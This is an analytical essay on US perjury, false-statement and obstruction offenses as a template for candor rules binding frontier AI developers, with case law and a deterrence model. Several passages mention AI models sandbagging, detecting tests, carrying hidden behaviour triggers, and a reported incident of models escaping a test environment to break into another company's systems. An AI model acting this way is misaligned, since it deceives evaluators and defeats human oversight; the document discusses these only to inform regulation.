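# Perjury, false-statement and obstruction offenses as a model for AI candor rules

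## The offenses and the question they raise for AI

Many legal systems treat lying to investigators or obstructing them as a crime separate from whatever they were investigating. The main crimes are perjury, false statements to officials and obstruction of justice. They matter for artificial intelligence because governments have begun to regulate the companies that build the most capable AI models, and regulators learn most of what they know about those models from the companies. These offenses are the obvious model for one possible response, a *candor rule*, which would impose a legal duty not to mislead those who check compliance and sometimes a duty to volunteer facts.

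### Three offenses against an inquiry

Suppose a warehouse owner locks the fire exits at night, violating the fire code, and one night the building burns. Locking the exits is the *underlying offense*, the wrong under inquiry. If the owner lies to an inspector that the exits were open, he commits a *false-statement offense*, a knowing lie to a public body on a material matter, with no oath required. If he repeats the lie in court after taking an oath, he commits *perjury*, a knowingly false statement on a material matter, made under oath. If he burns the night guard's logbook or presses the guard to back him up, he commits *obstruction*, which covers destroying evidence, influencing witnesses and similar ways of impeding an inquiry. The last three are *process offenses*, offenses against the inquiry itself.

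Someone can commit a process offense without committing an underlying one. The guard may never have touched a lock, but if he lies to the inspector to keep his job, he has committed a crime of his own. The owner can be punished for both kinds of offense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024), an overview of US federal law, judges sentencing a defendant for the underlying offense often increase the sentence for lies told during the investigation. The process offenses also overlap. The Congressional Research Service defines obstruction broadly enough to include violence and corruption as well as deceit. Murillo (2017), in *The Law of Lying*, notes that a single lie can be both a false statement and obstruction if the speaker meant to impede the inquiry.

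A statement is *material* if it could influence the decision of the body that receives it. The owner's answer about the exits is material, but a lie about what he had for dinner normally would not be. A lie can be material even if it fails, so the owner's false answer still counts if the inspector already has a photograph of the padlocks.

### The case for a separate penalty

The usual rationale for process offenses runs like this:

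1. Officials enforce rules through information about who did what.
2. Most of that information comes from the people under scrutiny, or from those close to them.
3. Whoever corrupts the information defeats every rule that officials enforce by means of it, all at once.
4. So corrupting it deserves a penalty of its own, perhaps a heavier one than the wrong it hides.

Just Security's *Not Mere “Process Crimes,” False Statements Prosecutions Are Serious*, a defense of such prosecutions from the time of the Mueller inquiry into Russian election interference, argues that if lying carried no penalty, people who had seen a friend commit a crime would have little incentive to tell the FBI the truth. Lies mislead investigators and prolong inquiries or cause them to fail.

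The US Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Alvarez had falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, and the Court struck down the law that made his claim a crime. In the lead opinion (reproduced by FindLaw), four justices wrote that falsity alone does not strip speech of constitutional protection. They distinguished perjury because it damages the working of the law and puts the soundness of court judgments at risk. This rationale supports a penalty for a false safety report to a regulator, but not for a chatbot that gives a user the wrong date for a battle.

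A single lie about a padlock hides only one fact, so the claim that a lie defeats all the rules at once is too strong as it stands. A general practice of lying would defeat them, but only if officials had no other way of finding out the truth. If an inspector can go and look at the door, a lie may only delay him by an afternoon. The argument is therefore stronger the more officials depend on the people they check for information.

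Making the penalty for a lie *heavier* than the penalty for the wrong it hides needs even more support. The heavier penalty is justified if the damage to enforcement outweighs the hidden wrong, or if a lighter penalty would leave lying profitable, but neither is true of every case. US federal law does not scale penalties this way. Most false statements and perjury carry a maximum of five years in prison, so the penalty for lying can exceed the penalty for a petty breach but is far below the penalty for murder.

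Murillo accepts the reasons for punishing lies but also sees a danger in doing so. Because a lie is often easier to prove than the wrong behind it, prosecutors may charge the lie instead and never have to prove the wrong. The US false-statement law is also so broad that no one could enforce it evenly.

### How much AI regulators depend on developers

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, though statutes define the term differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that outsiders usually do not know what data such a company used, what safety problems arose during development, or how the model performed on internal tests. Companies keep much of this information private, partly for legitimate reasons such as security and intellectual property. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because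 developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds that some facts, including where the training data came from, can only come from the developer. Whoever deploys the system, often the developer, holds the operating logs and incident records that a verifier would want.

Lawmakers have mostly accepted this arrangement. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions on evaluation and verification. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some provisions in both groups because the instrument offers a choice. The independent checks come at certification rather than during development.

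Regulators can learn about AI products sold to the public because users complain, researchers probe the products and competitors watch them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that none of this happens with a model that a company uses only in-house, so regulators cannot independently find out that the model exists, let alone what it can do. The paper adds that regulators need facts about computing power and capabilities to show that a statute covers a company, but have no authority to demand those facts until they have shown that the statute applies.

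Outside testers have narrowed the gap somewhat. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that until recently they mostly tested models through an external interface, and that company policies promised even this access only "as appropriate" or where feasible. Many of these tests came shortly before release. In the year's best-known incident, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests shortly before release could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

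Since then developers have let some evaluators inside. In March 2026 one staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, though Charnock and colleagues note that the evaluators could not query the model involved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team in October, to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding and the company's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, announcing a program with four organizations. One of the four, Apollo Research, says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its terms provide for six people to work for four months with scoped access and a right to explain publicly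 the limits of their work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that researchers who spoke to the broadcaster think the program falls far short of what OpenAI had promised.

Evaluators with good access still depend on the company for information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four participating companies supplied the models and the information. An embedded evaluator can catch lies more easily, but still reads logs the company kept and interviews its employees. The false-statement offense also protects public bodies, and METR is a private nonprofit, so a lie told only to METR would ordinarily fall outside it.

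*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) grants that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check. It judges the incentives to mislead weak, however, because published safety documents leave a written record that regulators can use if the claims later turn out to be false. That may be right, but it assumes that someone eventually finds out and that the company then faces consequences. A process offense is one way to impose them.

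### What a test result can hide

An *evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves, run by its developer or an outsider. Testers give the model tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and score what it does. The results are misleading if the model performs below its ability, which researchers call "sandbagging" and have observed in experiments. They are also misleading if the model detects the test and behaves better than it would in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

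*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that switches to harmful behavior when its input has a certain feature, which appears in at most a small share ε of test inputs but at least a much larger share δ of real ones. Testing such a model from the outside reveals little about the real risk. If ε is one in 10,000, there is about a 90 percent chance that 1,000 random test inputs will never include the feature. Tests that imitate real use help. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), such tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced rates on three measures of test awareness that were within a factor of 2.6 of those in actual use, much closer than with traditional tests.

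### Two possible duty-bearers

A candor rule could bind the developer or, in some sense, the AI system. The developer is the easy case in law because it is a legal person that can own property, sign reports and pay fines. The word "whoever" in the US statutes ordinarily covers companies, and a company generally answers for crimes that its employees commit within their authority and at least partly for its benefit. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts have convicted corporations of making false statements, but rarely if ever of perjury. The false-statement offense therefore looks like the closer model for developers. It also suits them because they deal with regulators mostly through written reports.

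An AI system is not currently a legal person. It has no money to pay a fine, and a prison sentence would mean nothing to it. Penalizing a model therefore has to mean something else, such as training it to make deceptive output less likely or withdrawing it from use. Whether these measures resemble legal penalties in any way that matters is an open question.

The model's behavior and the developer's reporting can also fail separately. Suppose a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms (sandbagging), and the developer reports the resulting harmless score in good faith. The regulator is misled, but the developer has committed no false-statement offense because it did not know the score was wrong. US law treats a speaker who chose not to know as one who knew, so a developer that ignored clear signs of sandbagging would have a weaker defense. Conversely, a model can behave the same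 way in every test while its developer leaves findings out of the report. A fine on the developer targets those omissions and affects the model's behavior only indirectly, by giving the developer a reason to look harder for sandbagging.

### Not lying and volunteering

A duty not to lie is much narrower than a duty to volunteer facts. In *Bronston v. United States*, which Murillo recounts, a lawyer in a bankruptcy proceeding asked a witness whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The witness replied that his company had once had one, which was true but hid the personal account he had held for about five years. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out his perjury conviction, holding that a literally true answer is not perjury even if the witness meant to mislead, and that the questioner is responsible for pressing for a clear answer. Similarly, prosecutors who charge someone with concealing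 a fact under the US false-statement law must prove that the person had a legal duty to disclose it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imposes both duties on the companies it licenses. Under part (a) of its rule *Completeness and accuracy of information*, whatever a company provides must be complete and accurate in all material respects. Under part (b), the company must also volunteer significant information. In a draft notice that its secretary circulated, Chilk (1987), *Staff Requirements*, the commission said it cannot do its job unless licensees are accurate and forthright with it. Many who commented on the proposal opposed part (b), and several called it vague and predicted that cautious companies would flood the commission with paper. The commission replied that a company need report only what it has recognized as significant, and does not have to guess what the regulator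 might find material. That answers the complaint about vagueness, but it might tempt a company to avoid recognizing information as significant. The commission's answer was that it could look for objective signs of what a company had recognized.

For AI, the gap between the two duties is wide. *Position: AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) lists ways a developer's report can mislead without a false sentence: choosing favorable metrics, leaving out bad ones, and testing on unrepresentative examples. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a possible current example. By his account, Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", while a private version of the report, which METR read, put the central estimate just under two. It said that estimate was more likely too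 high than too low, and that a speedup above two was plausible. If the account is accurate, the public sentence matched the company's best estimate but left out its doubts, and a ban on lying would do little to prevent that omission.

*Bronston* makes the questioner responsible for asking the right questions. But a regulator cannot ask about an internal model it does not know exists, so for AI the duty to volunteer information may matter more than the duty not to lie.

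How much of the legal model is worth copying depends on three questions. The first is whether its rationale is sound, including the claim that corrupting an inquiry can deserve more punishment than the wrong being investigated. The second is whether the penalties make people and companies lie less or just take more care not to get caught. The third is whether the penalties carry over to AI, which needs separate answers for the developer and the AI system because only the developer can pay a fine.

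## What the statutes and court rulings punish

US federal law has several overlapping offenses for misleading the government, and they treat similar deceptions very differently. An executive who lies to a federal inspector about a test faces up to five years in prison, but she faces up to twenty if she fakes the test log instead. She may face no penalty if she misleads the inspector with an answer that is true.

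### Lies without an oath

The broadest false-statement offense is section 1001 of Title 18, the part of the US Code that holds most federal crimes. Under *18 U.S. Code § 1001*, a person can commit it in three ways:

- hiding a material fact "by any trick, scheme, or device"
- making a materially false, fictitious or fraudulent statement
- making or using a document that the person knows to contain such a statement

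Prosecutors must also prove that the person acted "knowingly and willfully" and that the matter fell within the jurisdiction of a branch of the federal government. According to the Congressional Research Service, "willfully" means the person knew the conduct was unlawful. The person does not have to have known that a federal agency had authority over the matter.

Several appeals courts have applied section 1001 to lies told to state, local or private bodies where federal money or federal rules were involved, though one court refused when the lie was told to a private company working under a federal contract. A lie to a private evaluator such as METR might therefore violate the statute in some courts, if the government paid for or required the test. Section 1001 does not cover what parties and their lawyers submit to a judge in their own case, and for Congress it covers only administrative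 matters and authorized investigations.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or eight in cases involving terrorism and certain sex offenses. A company cannot go to prison, so the main penalty for a developer is a fine of up to $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the offense if that is more. A $500,000 fine is tiny for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on one model. Twice the gain or loss could be a large sum, but prosecutors would have to calculate how much the company gained by lying about a safety test.

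Section 1001 grew out of the False Claims Act of 1863, which Congress passed after a run of frauds on the government during the Civil War. That act punished lies only when they supported a false claim for payment. In 1918 Congress extended the law to other lies meant to cheat the government, but the Supreme Court soon read that to mean cheating it out of money or property. The most relevant change came in 1934, when Congress dropped the requirement of financial loss at the Interior Department's request. Oil producers had been pumping more than their quotas and filing false reports to hide it, which cost the Treasury nothing but left the department unable to enforce the limits. After the change, the law protected the information regulators work with as well as public funds. In 1996, after the Supreme Court had held that section 1001 did not cover false statements made to courts, Congress extended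 it to all three branches and wrote a materiality requirement into the text.

### Lies under oath

The older of the two main perjury statutes, section 1621, applies wherever federal law authorizes an oath, including before agencies. A witness violates it by willfully stating something material that she does not believe to be true. Section 1621 also covers unsworn written declarations signed "under penalty of perjury". Lawmakers could use such declarations for safety reports, although the Congressional Research Service notes that prosecutors seem to have charged only individuals, not companies, over them.

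Section 1621 keeps the common-law *two-witness rule*. To prove that a statement was false, prosecutors need either two witnesses or one witness and independent evidence that supports the testimony.

Congress wrote section 1623 to make perjury easier to prove, but only in federal courts and before grand juries. It dropped the two-witness rule and replaced "willfully" with "knowingly". If a witness makes two sworn statements that cannot both be true, prosecutors can win a conviction without showing which one was false.

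Both statutes carry a maximum sentence of five years, the same as section 1001, so an oath does not raise the maximum. It does give the defendant some extra procedural protection, at least under section 1621.

### Interfering with an inquiry

Section 1505 covers anyone who obstructs or tries to obstruct a pending federal agency proceeding or a congressional inquiry, either "corruptly" or by threats or force. The maximum sentence is again five years in most cases.

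Section 1512 covers interference with witnesses and evidence in an "official proceeding", which includes court cases, grand juries, congressional hearings and agency proceedings authorized by law. One part punishes people who intimidate, mislead or corruptly persuade someone to change their testimony or withhold documents. Another punishes destroying or hiding records to keep them out of the proceeding, or "otherwise" obstructing it. Both carry up to twenty years in prison, and violence against a witness can carry more. The section applies even if the proceeding has not started.

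Congress enacted the newer Section 1519 after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, shredded documents (Scavone, 2026, *Supreme Court argument highlights the reach of Federal Records-Falsification Law*). It applies to anyone who knowingly destroys, alters, hides or falsifies a record, document or tangible object with intent to impede a federal investigation or the "proper administration" of any matter within an agency's jurisdiction. The statute doesn't require an official proceeding or an open investigation, because acting in contemplation of one is enough. The maximum sentence is twenty years in prison.

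The Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. United States* (2026) shows how little a person has to do to violate section 1519. While working at Twitter in San Francisco, Ahmad Abouammo passed confidential information about two Saudi dissidents to a Saudi official, who paid him $300,000. When FBI agents later visited his home in Seattle, he told them the money was for consulting. They asked for paperwork, so he went upstairs, made a fake invoice and emailed it to one of them. The file's date and time exposed the forgery after the agents returned to San Francisco.

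The dispute was about where the trial should have taken place. The Court held unanimously that it had to be in Seattle, because the crime was complete when Abouammo made the invoice with the necessary intent. He did not have to send it to anyone, and it did not have to affect the investigation. On the same reasoning, a developer's employee who rewrites a test log to mislead a federal agency commits the offense when they rewrite it, even if the agency never asks for the log.

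| Section | What prosecutors must prove, in brief | Usual maximum in prison |
|---|---|---|
| 1001 | A knowing and willful lie, or a scheme to conceal, on a material point in a federal matter | 5 years |
| 1621 | A willful lie on a material point, under oath or penalty of perjury | 5 years |
| 1623 | A knowing lie on a material point, under oath or penalty of perjury, in a federal court or grand jury proceeding | 5 years |
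| 1505 | Corruptly obstructing a pending agency proceeding or congressional inquiry | 5 years |
| 1512(b) and (c) | Tampering with witnesses or evidence for an official proceeding | 20 years |
| 1519 | Falsifying, hiding or destroying records to impede a federal matter | 20 years |

### When the cover-up carries more

Whether a cover-up carries a longer maximum sentence than the crime depends on what the person is hiding and how. Wire fraud, the usual federal charge for swindling people by phone or online, carries up to twenty years in prison, or thirty if it affects a bank, while lying to investigators about it carries up to five. Tax evasion carries up to five years, the same as a false statement about it.

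In workplace safety, by contrast, federal law allows a longer sentence for the cover-up than for a fatal violation. An employer whose willful violation of a federal safety standard kills a worker faces at most six months in prison on a first conviction. If he then falsifies the maintenance records to mislead investigators, he faces up to twenty years.

The usual rationale does not easily explain that ratio. The maximum is the same whether forged maintenance records hide a pattern of deaths, where a severe penalty makes sense, or one broken ladder. It stays the same even if investigators spot the forgery within an hour. The ratio arose because two Congresses legislated decades apart on different subjects, and neither weighed the wrong against its concealment. Maximums are also a poor guide to actual sentences, which depend heavily on federal sentencing guidelines.

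### Why courts allow these penalties

One reason courts give is that people who object to a question have better options than lying. In *Bryson v. United States* (1969), a union officer had been convicted under section 1001 of falsely swearing in an affidavit that he was not affiliated with the Communist Party. Unions then needed such affidavits from their officers to use the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that handles labor disputes. Bryson argued that this requirement was unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court held that his argument made no difference to his conviction, because the law offers ways to challenge the government's right to ask a question without lying.

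The Supreme Court extended the point in *United States v. Knox* (1969), decided the same day. Knox had put false information on tax forms for gamblers. The lower court thought the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination would have protected him if he had filed nothing. The justices held that someone who pretends to comply with a requirement cannot defend the fraud by attacking the requirement. So a developer that thinks a reporting law is unconstitutional can challenge it in court, or refuse to file and defend the refusal, but it cannot file a false report and raise the objection once caught.

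That is a good argument as long as the honest options are real. Refusing would have cut Bryson's union off from the Board, but the Court still preferred an open refusal to a false affidavit. I think the reason is easy to see from the agency's side.

 An agency that meets a refusal knows it is missing an answer, while one that accepts a false affidavit does not.

A second reason is that false answers damage the inquiry. In the Supreme Court's *Brogan v. United States* (1998), federal agents asked Brogan, another union officer, at his home whether he had taken cash or gifts from a company whose workers the union represented. He said "no", though he had. His lawyers argued that section 1001 covers only lies that "pervert governmental functions", and that a simple denial does not. *1001 Is the Loneliest Number* quotes Justice Scalia's reply that an investigation exists to uncover the truth, so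 any falsehood about its subject perverts it. This doesn't describe Brogan's own lie well, because the agents already had company records showing the payments. It is more convincing as a claim about what would happen if everyone were free to deny everything.

Some judges have pointed to the growing complexity of government. The *Criminal Tax Manual* quotes a 1975 appeals court opinion, *United States v. Beer*, on "a complexity that renders vital the truthful reporting of material data". This rationale fits AI best, because regulators depend on reports about systems they could not easily examine themselves.

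*Alvarez*, the 2012 case about the false claim to a medal, explains how these laws survive the constitutional protection of free speech. The lead opinion accepted laws against perjury and against lying to officials. Justice Breyer, whose vote and Justice Kagan's were needed for a majority, wrote that laws against lying usually have limits, such as proof of a specific harm, that keep them from covering harmless falsehoods. For lies to officials, he cited the requirement that the lie be material and the likelihood that it would interfere with a department's work. A candor rule for statements to a regulator fits that description much better than one for everything a developer says in public.

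### What the courts have declined to punish

The literal-truth rule from *Bronston* protects witnesses from a jury's guesses about what they meant to imply. The questioner is usually a trained lawyer and can ask again. Lower courts have kept the rule narrow. According to the Congressional Research Service, a question too vague for anyone to understand cannot support a conviction, but ordinary ambiguity is no defense for a witness who understood the question and lied.

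The materiality requirement protects people from prosecution over trivial errors. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the trial judge had told the jury that false statements in federal housing loan documents were material as a matter of law. The Supreme Court held that the jury must decide materiality, because a defendant has a right to a jury's verdict on every element of the crime. A jury might therefore have to decide whether a test result that an AI developer omitted could have influenced an agency. However, Section 1014, which covers lies meant to influence certain lenders and federal financial bodies, does not require materiality.

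In *Brogan*, the Court refused to exempt the "exculpatory no", a bare denial of guilt, because it found no such exception in the statute's text. Many appeals courts had exempted these denials, partly because people deny things by reflex when agents turn up at the door. The Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Law*, a note on the decision, gave the same warning as Murillo, that prosecutors may charge a lie in place of a crime they cannot prove. Justice Ginsburg agreed with the result but worried that agents could create a crime by asking a question they already knew the answer to. The Justice Department's policy is not to charge a suspect who merely denies guilt under questioning, but the department can change that policy, so it protects suspects less than a legal rule would.

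*Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) limits when a company can be convicted for persuading employees to destroy documents. As Enron's troubles grew, Andersen's managers reminded staff to follow the firm's document retention policy, which in practice meant shredding. A jury convicted the firm under section 1512 of corruptly persuading employees to destroy documents, and the firm largely went out of business. The Supreme Court later unanimously reversed the conviction because the jury instructions had allowed it even if Andersen honestly believed it was acting lawfully. The Court required "consciousness of wrongdoing" and a link to a particular official proceeding that the firm had in mind. Without these limits, the files that businesses routinely delete for ordinary reasons might look like criminal destruction in hindsight.

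Two later cases narrowed the obstruction statutes. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), an inspector found undersized fish on a commercial boat, a civil violation with no prison term attached. The captain had his crew throw the fish overboard, and prosecutors charged him under section 1519 with destroying a "tangible object". The Court threw out his conviction on that charge by five votes to four. The lead opinion read "tangible object" to mean something people use to record or preserve information, which excludes fish. AI test logs would clearly qualify as records. It is less clear whether a trained model would be covered, because developers build models to perform tasks rather than to keep records, even though deleting one could destroy the best evidence of what it did.

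*Fischer v. United States* (2024) arose from the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Prosecutors had used the words "otherwise obstructs" in section 1512 against a man who joined the crowd that interrupted Congress. The Court held that those words cover only interference with the availability or integrity of the records, documents, objects or other things used in the proceeding. On the government's reading, a protester or lobbyist who held up a hearing could have faced twenty years in prison. Together, *Yates* and *Fischer* narrow the most heavily punished obstruction offenses toward interference with evidence, where the usual rationale for them is strongest.

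The recent limit that matters most for AI comes from the Supreme Court's *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans, the first for $110,000. The bank failed, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation took over the debt. When its loan servicer billed him for about $269,000 including interest, he disputed the figure and said he had borrowed $110,000, which was true of the first loan. A jury convicted him under section 1014.

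*Thompson v. United States* (2026), a University of Alabama commentary on the case, explains that appeals courts had disagreed about such half-truths. The Sixth Circuit required a statement that was actually false, while the Seventh, which heard Thompson's appeal, accepted a misleading one. The justices unanimously sided with the narrower view, reasoning that Congress must have meant the difference when it wrote "false" in section 1014 and "false or misleading" in many other laws. One example from the argument was a doctor who tells a patient "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" when 99 of the patients died. That statement is true but misleading, and a developer could talk about its safety tests in the same way.

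The Court sent Thompson's case back for the lower court to decide whether a reasonable jury could find his statements false in context. Justice Alito gave the example of a child who has eaten twelve cookies. When her mother asks whether she ate them all, she answers, "I ate three." In that setting she is telling her mother that she ate *only* three, which is false. A memo from the law firm Cadwalader, *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements from False Statement Liability*, says the decision could also affect cases under similar statutes.

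### Staying silent, handing over records and taking a lie back

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows people to refuse to give answers that could incriminate them, but not to answer falsely. In *United States v. Wong* (1977), the Supreme Court applied this even to a grand jury witness whose limited English had kept her from understanding the warning about her right to silence. The Court held that being caught between an incriminating truth and a lie does not excuse perjury.

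According to the Congressional Research Service's note on *Brogan*, prosecutors may later present a suspect's silence as a sign of guilt. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Salinas v. Texas* (2013) for a man who went quiet during a voluntary police interview without expressly claiming the privilege against self-incrimination. The safest course for someone in Brogan's position was to say that he would not answer without a lawyer.

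Companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation, which exists by permission of the state, cannot refuse to produce its records because they would incriminate it. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court applied the rule to a man who was the president and sole shareholder of his companies. He had to hand over their records even if they incriminated him personally, because he held them on the companies' behalf. Prosecutors could not, however, tell the jury that he had produced them. The Court's practical reason was that most evidence of corporate crime is in corporate files, so a privilege would make much of that crime impossible to prosecute.

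A developer cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment to resist a valid subpoena for its test logs. It can still contest the subpoena as too broad, or withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. Its engineers can refuse to give testimony that would incriminate them personally. But a subpoena only helps an agency that knows roughly what to ask for, and producing documents will not reveal a test that nobody wrote down.

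The law gives witnesses only a limited chance to take back a lie. Under section 1623(d), a witness who admits in the same court or grand jury proceeding that her testimony was false can avoid prosecution under that section. The statute lists two conditions: that the lie has not yet substantially affected the proceeding, and that it has not become clear that someone has exposed the lie or will. Courts disagree about whether the witness must meet both or only one. Suppose a witness lies to a grand jury on Monday, prosecutors find an email on Tuesday that proves it, and she hears about the email and confesses on Wednesday, before the lie has affected the proceeding. According to the Congressional Research Service, most appeals courts would deny her the defense because it was already clear that the lie would be exposed. The Eighth Circuit would allow it because the statute joins the two conditions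 with "or".

The majority view rewards people who come forward before anyone catches them. The Eighth Circuit's reading would bring in more corrections, but it also lets a witness wait to see whether the lie works. Neither reading protects someone charged under section 1621 or section 1001, where the crime is complete once the person makes the statement. A quick correction may still suggest that the speaker never meant to deceive, or that the statement could not have influenced anyone. But a company that knowingly files a false report and corrects it a month later has no right to a defense based on the correction, and any credit for it is up to prosecutors.

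### A true answer about a test

Suppose a federal agency is reviewing a new AI model. In March the developer ran ten trials testing whether the model could break into a simulated company network, and it failed every time. In April engineers gave it better tools, and it succeeded in 12 of 40 trials. An official asks an executive whether the model has ever broken into the simulated network. She knows about the April results but replies that the model failed all ten trials in March.

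If she is under oath, *Bronston* probably protects her. Her answer is true and does not respond to the question, much like the answer about the company's Swiss account. The official should have noticed the words "in March" and asked about later trials.

If she is not under oath, the charge would be a false statement under section 1001. The U.S. Department of Justice's archived manual page *912. Falsity* advises that a misleading statement generally cannot support a conviction unless it is also false. *Thompson* supports the same conclusion, although it concerned a different statute and section 1001 also contains the word "fraudulent".

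The outcome could change if the official asked how the model did in testing and the executive said that it failed all ten times. She would then seem to be giving the complete results, like the child with the cookies, and a jury could find the answer false in context. So, oddly, she is safer the more obviously she dodges the question. Alito conceded that no clear line separates statements that are false in context from merely misleading ones, so a careful lawyer would not want her to rely on either answer.

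Section 1505 may close part of the gap. After an appeals court found the word "corruptly" too vague to cover a White House official's lies to Congress in the Iran-Contra affair, Congress defined the word to include "making a false or misleading statement". The Supreme Court cited that definition in *Thompson* as an example of a law that does cover misleading statements. The section requires a pending proceeding, and an informal inquiry might not count. If the agency's review does count, and the executive meant to obstruct it, her original answer could be a crime even though every word was true. Section 1519 would become relevant if she also hid the April logs to keep them from the agency.

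That leaves the concealment clause of section 1001, which does not require a false statement. Prosecutors would have to show that she hid the April results through a trick or scheme, and that she had a legal duty to disclose them. The Congressional Research Service cites rulings that require a specific duty to disclose, with fair notice of it, rather than a general duty to be honest. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court held that answering one question does not create a duty to disclose all the relevant facts. With no rule requiring developers to report tests, the charge would fail. If a federal regulation required them to report every trial of this kind, the same omission, as part of a scheme to hide the results, could bring five years in prison under the current section 1001.

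## What legal theory and economic models say about punishing concealment

Legal theorists and economists have both considered how heavily a legal system should punish concealment, which cannot be answered from the federal maximums alone. The theorists have asked what a cover-up adds to the wrong it hides, while the economists have asked what penalty would deter one. Some economists doubt that heavier penalties are the best way to prevent cover-ups.

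### What a cover-up adds to the wrong it hides

In 2007 John Browne resigned as chief executive of the oil company BP amid allegations that he had lied to a court. He had testified falsely about how he met a former partner while suing to stop a newspaper from publishing details of his private life. In *Sex, Lies, and Petroleum* (2007), law professor Stuart Green used the case to propose three things a prosecutor should weigh before charging someone over a cover-up. Green had published a longer article on the morality of cover-up offenses, "Uncovering the Cover-up Crimes", in 2005.

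Green weighs three factors in deciding whether Browne should have been prosecuted for lying. The first is the seriousness of what the person hid. The more harmful the hidden conduct, the stronger the public's interest in knowing about it, and the more damage the cover-up is likely to do. Browne had hidden something private and legal. The second is the setting of the lie. Green thinks it is worse to lie in a case you started yourself, as Browne did, than to lie to protect yourself from a government investigation. The third is how much the lie hindered the proceedings. In Browne's case, other evidence quickly brought out the truth. Green advised against prosecution because only the setting of the lie counted in favor of it.

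Green's leniency toward self-protection matches his earlier work. In *Lying, Misleading, and Falsely Denying*, he gives false denials a special moral status, and he thinks this status helps explain why courts exempted the "exculpatory no" for so long before *Brogan*.

A reader commented on the post that if Browne were let off, business leaders would conclude that perjury is fine when the matter is minor. That is a fair objection to exempting failed lies in advance, because people who lie do not expect to fail. It is a weaker objection to using the three factors to decide whom to charge or how long a sentence to impose.

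Green ties much of the wrong in a cover-up to the wrong it hides. That fits the claim that concealment disables enforcement, which supports making concealment a separate offense. Without one, the law would not cover people like the night guard in the warehouse example, who could lie to the inspector without having locked anything. A company that breaks a rule and hides it also does more harm than one that breaks the same rule and admits it, so it should face a higher total penalty.

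The claim gives much less support to punishing the concealment more heavily than the violation. A lie like the one about the padlocks hides a single wrong, and hiding it can hardly do more harm than the wrong itself, unless the danger continues. But an engineer who disables a factory's emissions monitor hides every later leak, including leaks that nobody has planned yet, and disabling the monitor may well be worse than any single leak. For an ordinary lie about a single violation, the case for a heavier penalty has to come from deterrence.

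### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a company has broken a rule and faces a penalty S if investigators find out. They find out with probability p if the company hides nothing, and with a lower probability q if it conceals the violation. Concealment costs the company c, for example in staff time. Investigators discover the concealment itself with probability r, and the company then pays a further penalty T.

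If the company hides nothing, its expected cost (the average over many such cases) is pS. If it conceals the violation, its expected cost is qS + c + rT. A company that cares only about expected cost stops gaining from concealment once the second figure is at least as large as the first, which means:

T ≥ ((p − q)S − c) / r

In an invented example, the penalty for a violation is $1 million, and concealment costs nothing and cuts the chance of discovery from 50 percent to 10 percent. Concealment then saves the company $400,000 in expected penalties. If investigators discover one concealment in five, the penalty for concealment, T, must be five times that saving, or $2 million, to offset it.

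In this example, they discover concealment more often than concealed violations. This can happen in practice, because an empty filing cabinet may prove that someone shredded the files without proving what was in them.

The penalty for concealment has to exceed the penalty for the violation when (p − q)S − c is greater than rS. If concealment is free, this means that it must reduce the chance of discovering the violation by more than the chance that investigators discover the concealment (p − q > r). The example meets this condition, because concealment reduces the chance of discovering the violation by 40 percentage points and investigators have a 20 percent chance of discovering the concealment. If they discovered half of all concealment, a penalty of $800,000 would be enough, and that is less than the penalty for the violation. If concealment cost the company $400,000 or more, it would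 be unprofitable even without a penalty. So deterrence only sometimes requires a heavier penalty for concealment than for the violation.

As r approaches zero, the required penalty grows without limit. It is $40 million if investigators discover one concealment in a hundred, and $400 million if they discover one in a thousand. Few companies could pay such fines for a $1 million violation. The fines would also conflict with Green's view that a lie deserves less punishment when it does little to hinder an investigation, because they would often fall on companies whose concealment had failed.

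The required penalty also grows with the size of the violation. With the same probabilities, and if concealment costs nothing, a $10,000 violation requires a $20,000 penalty and a $1 billion violation requires a $2 billion one. A flat five-year maximum sentence can't scale this way, but the alternative fine for companies, twice the gain from the offense, does. If a court counted the $400,000 saving as the gain, however, the fine would be $800,000, which is far too small here. A fine of twice the gain removes the profit from lying only if investigators catch at least half the lies.

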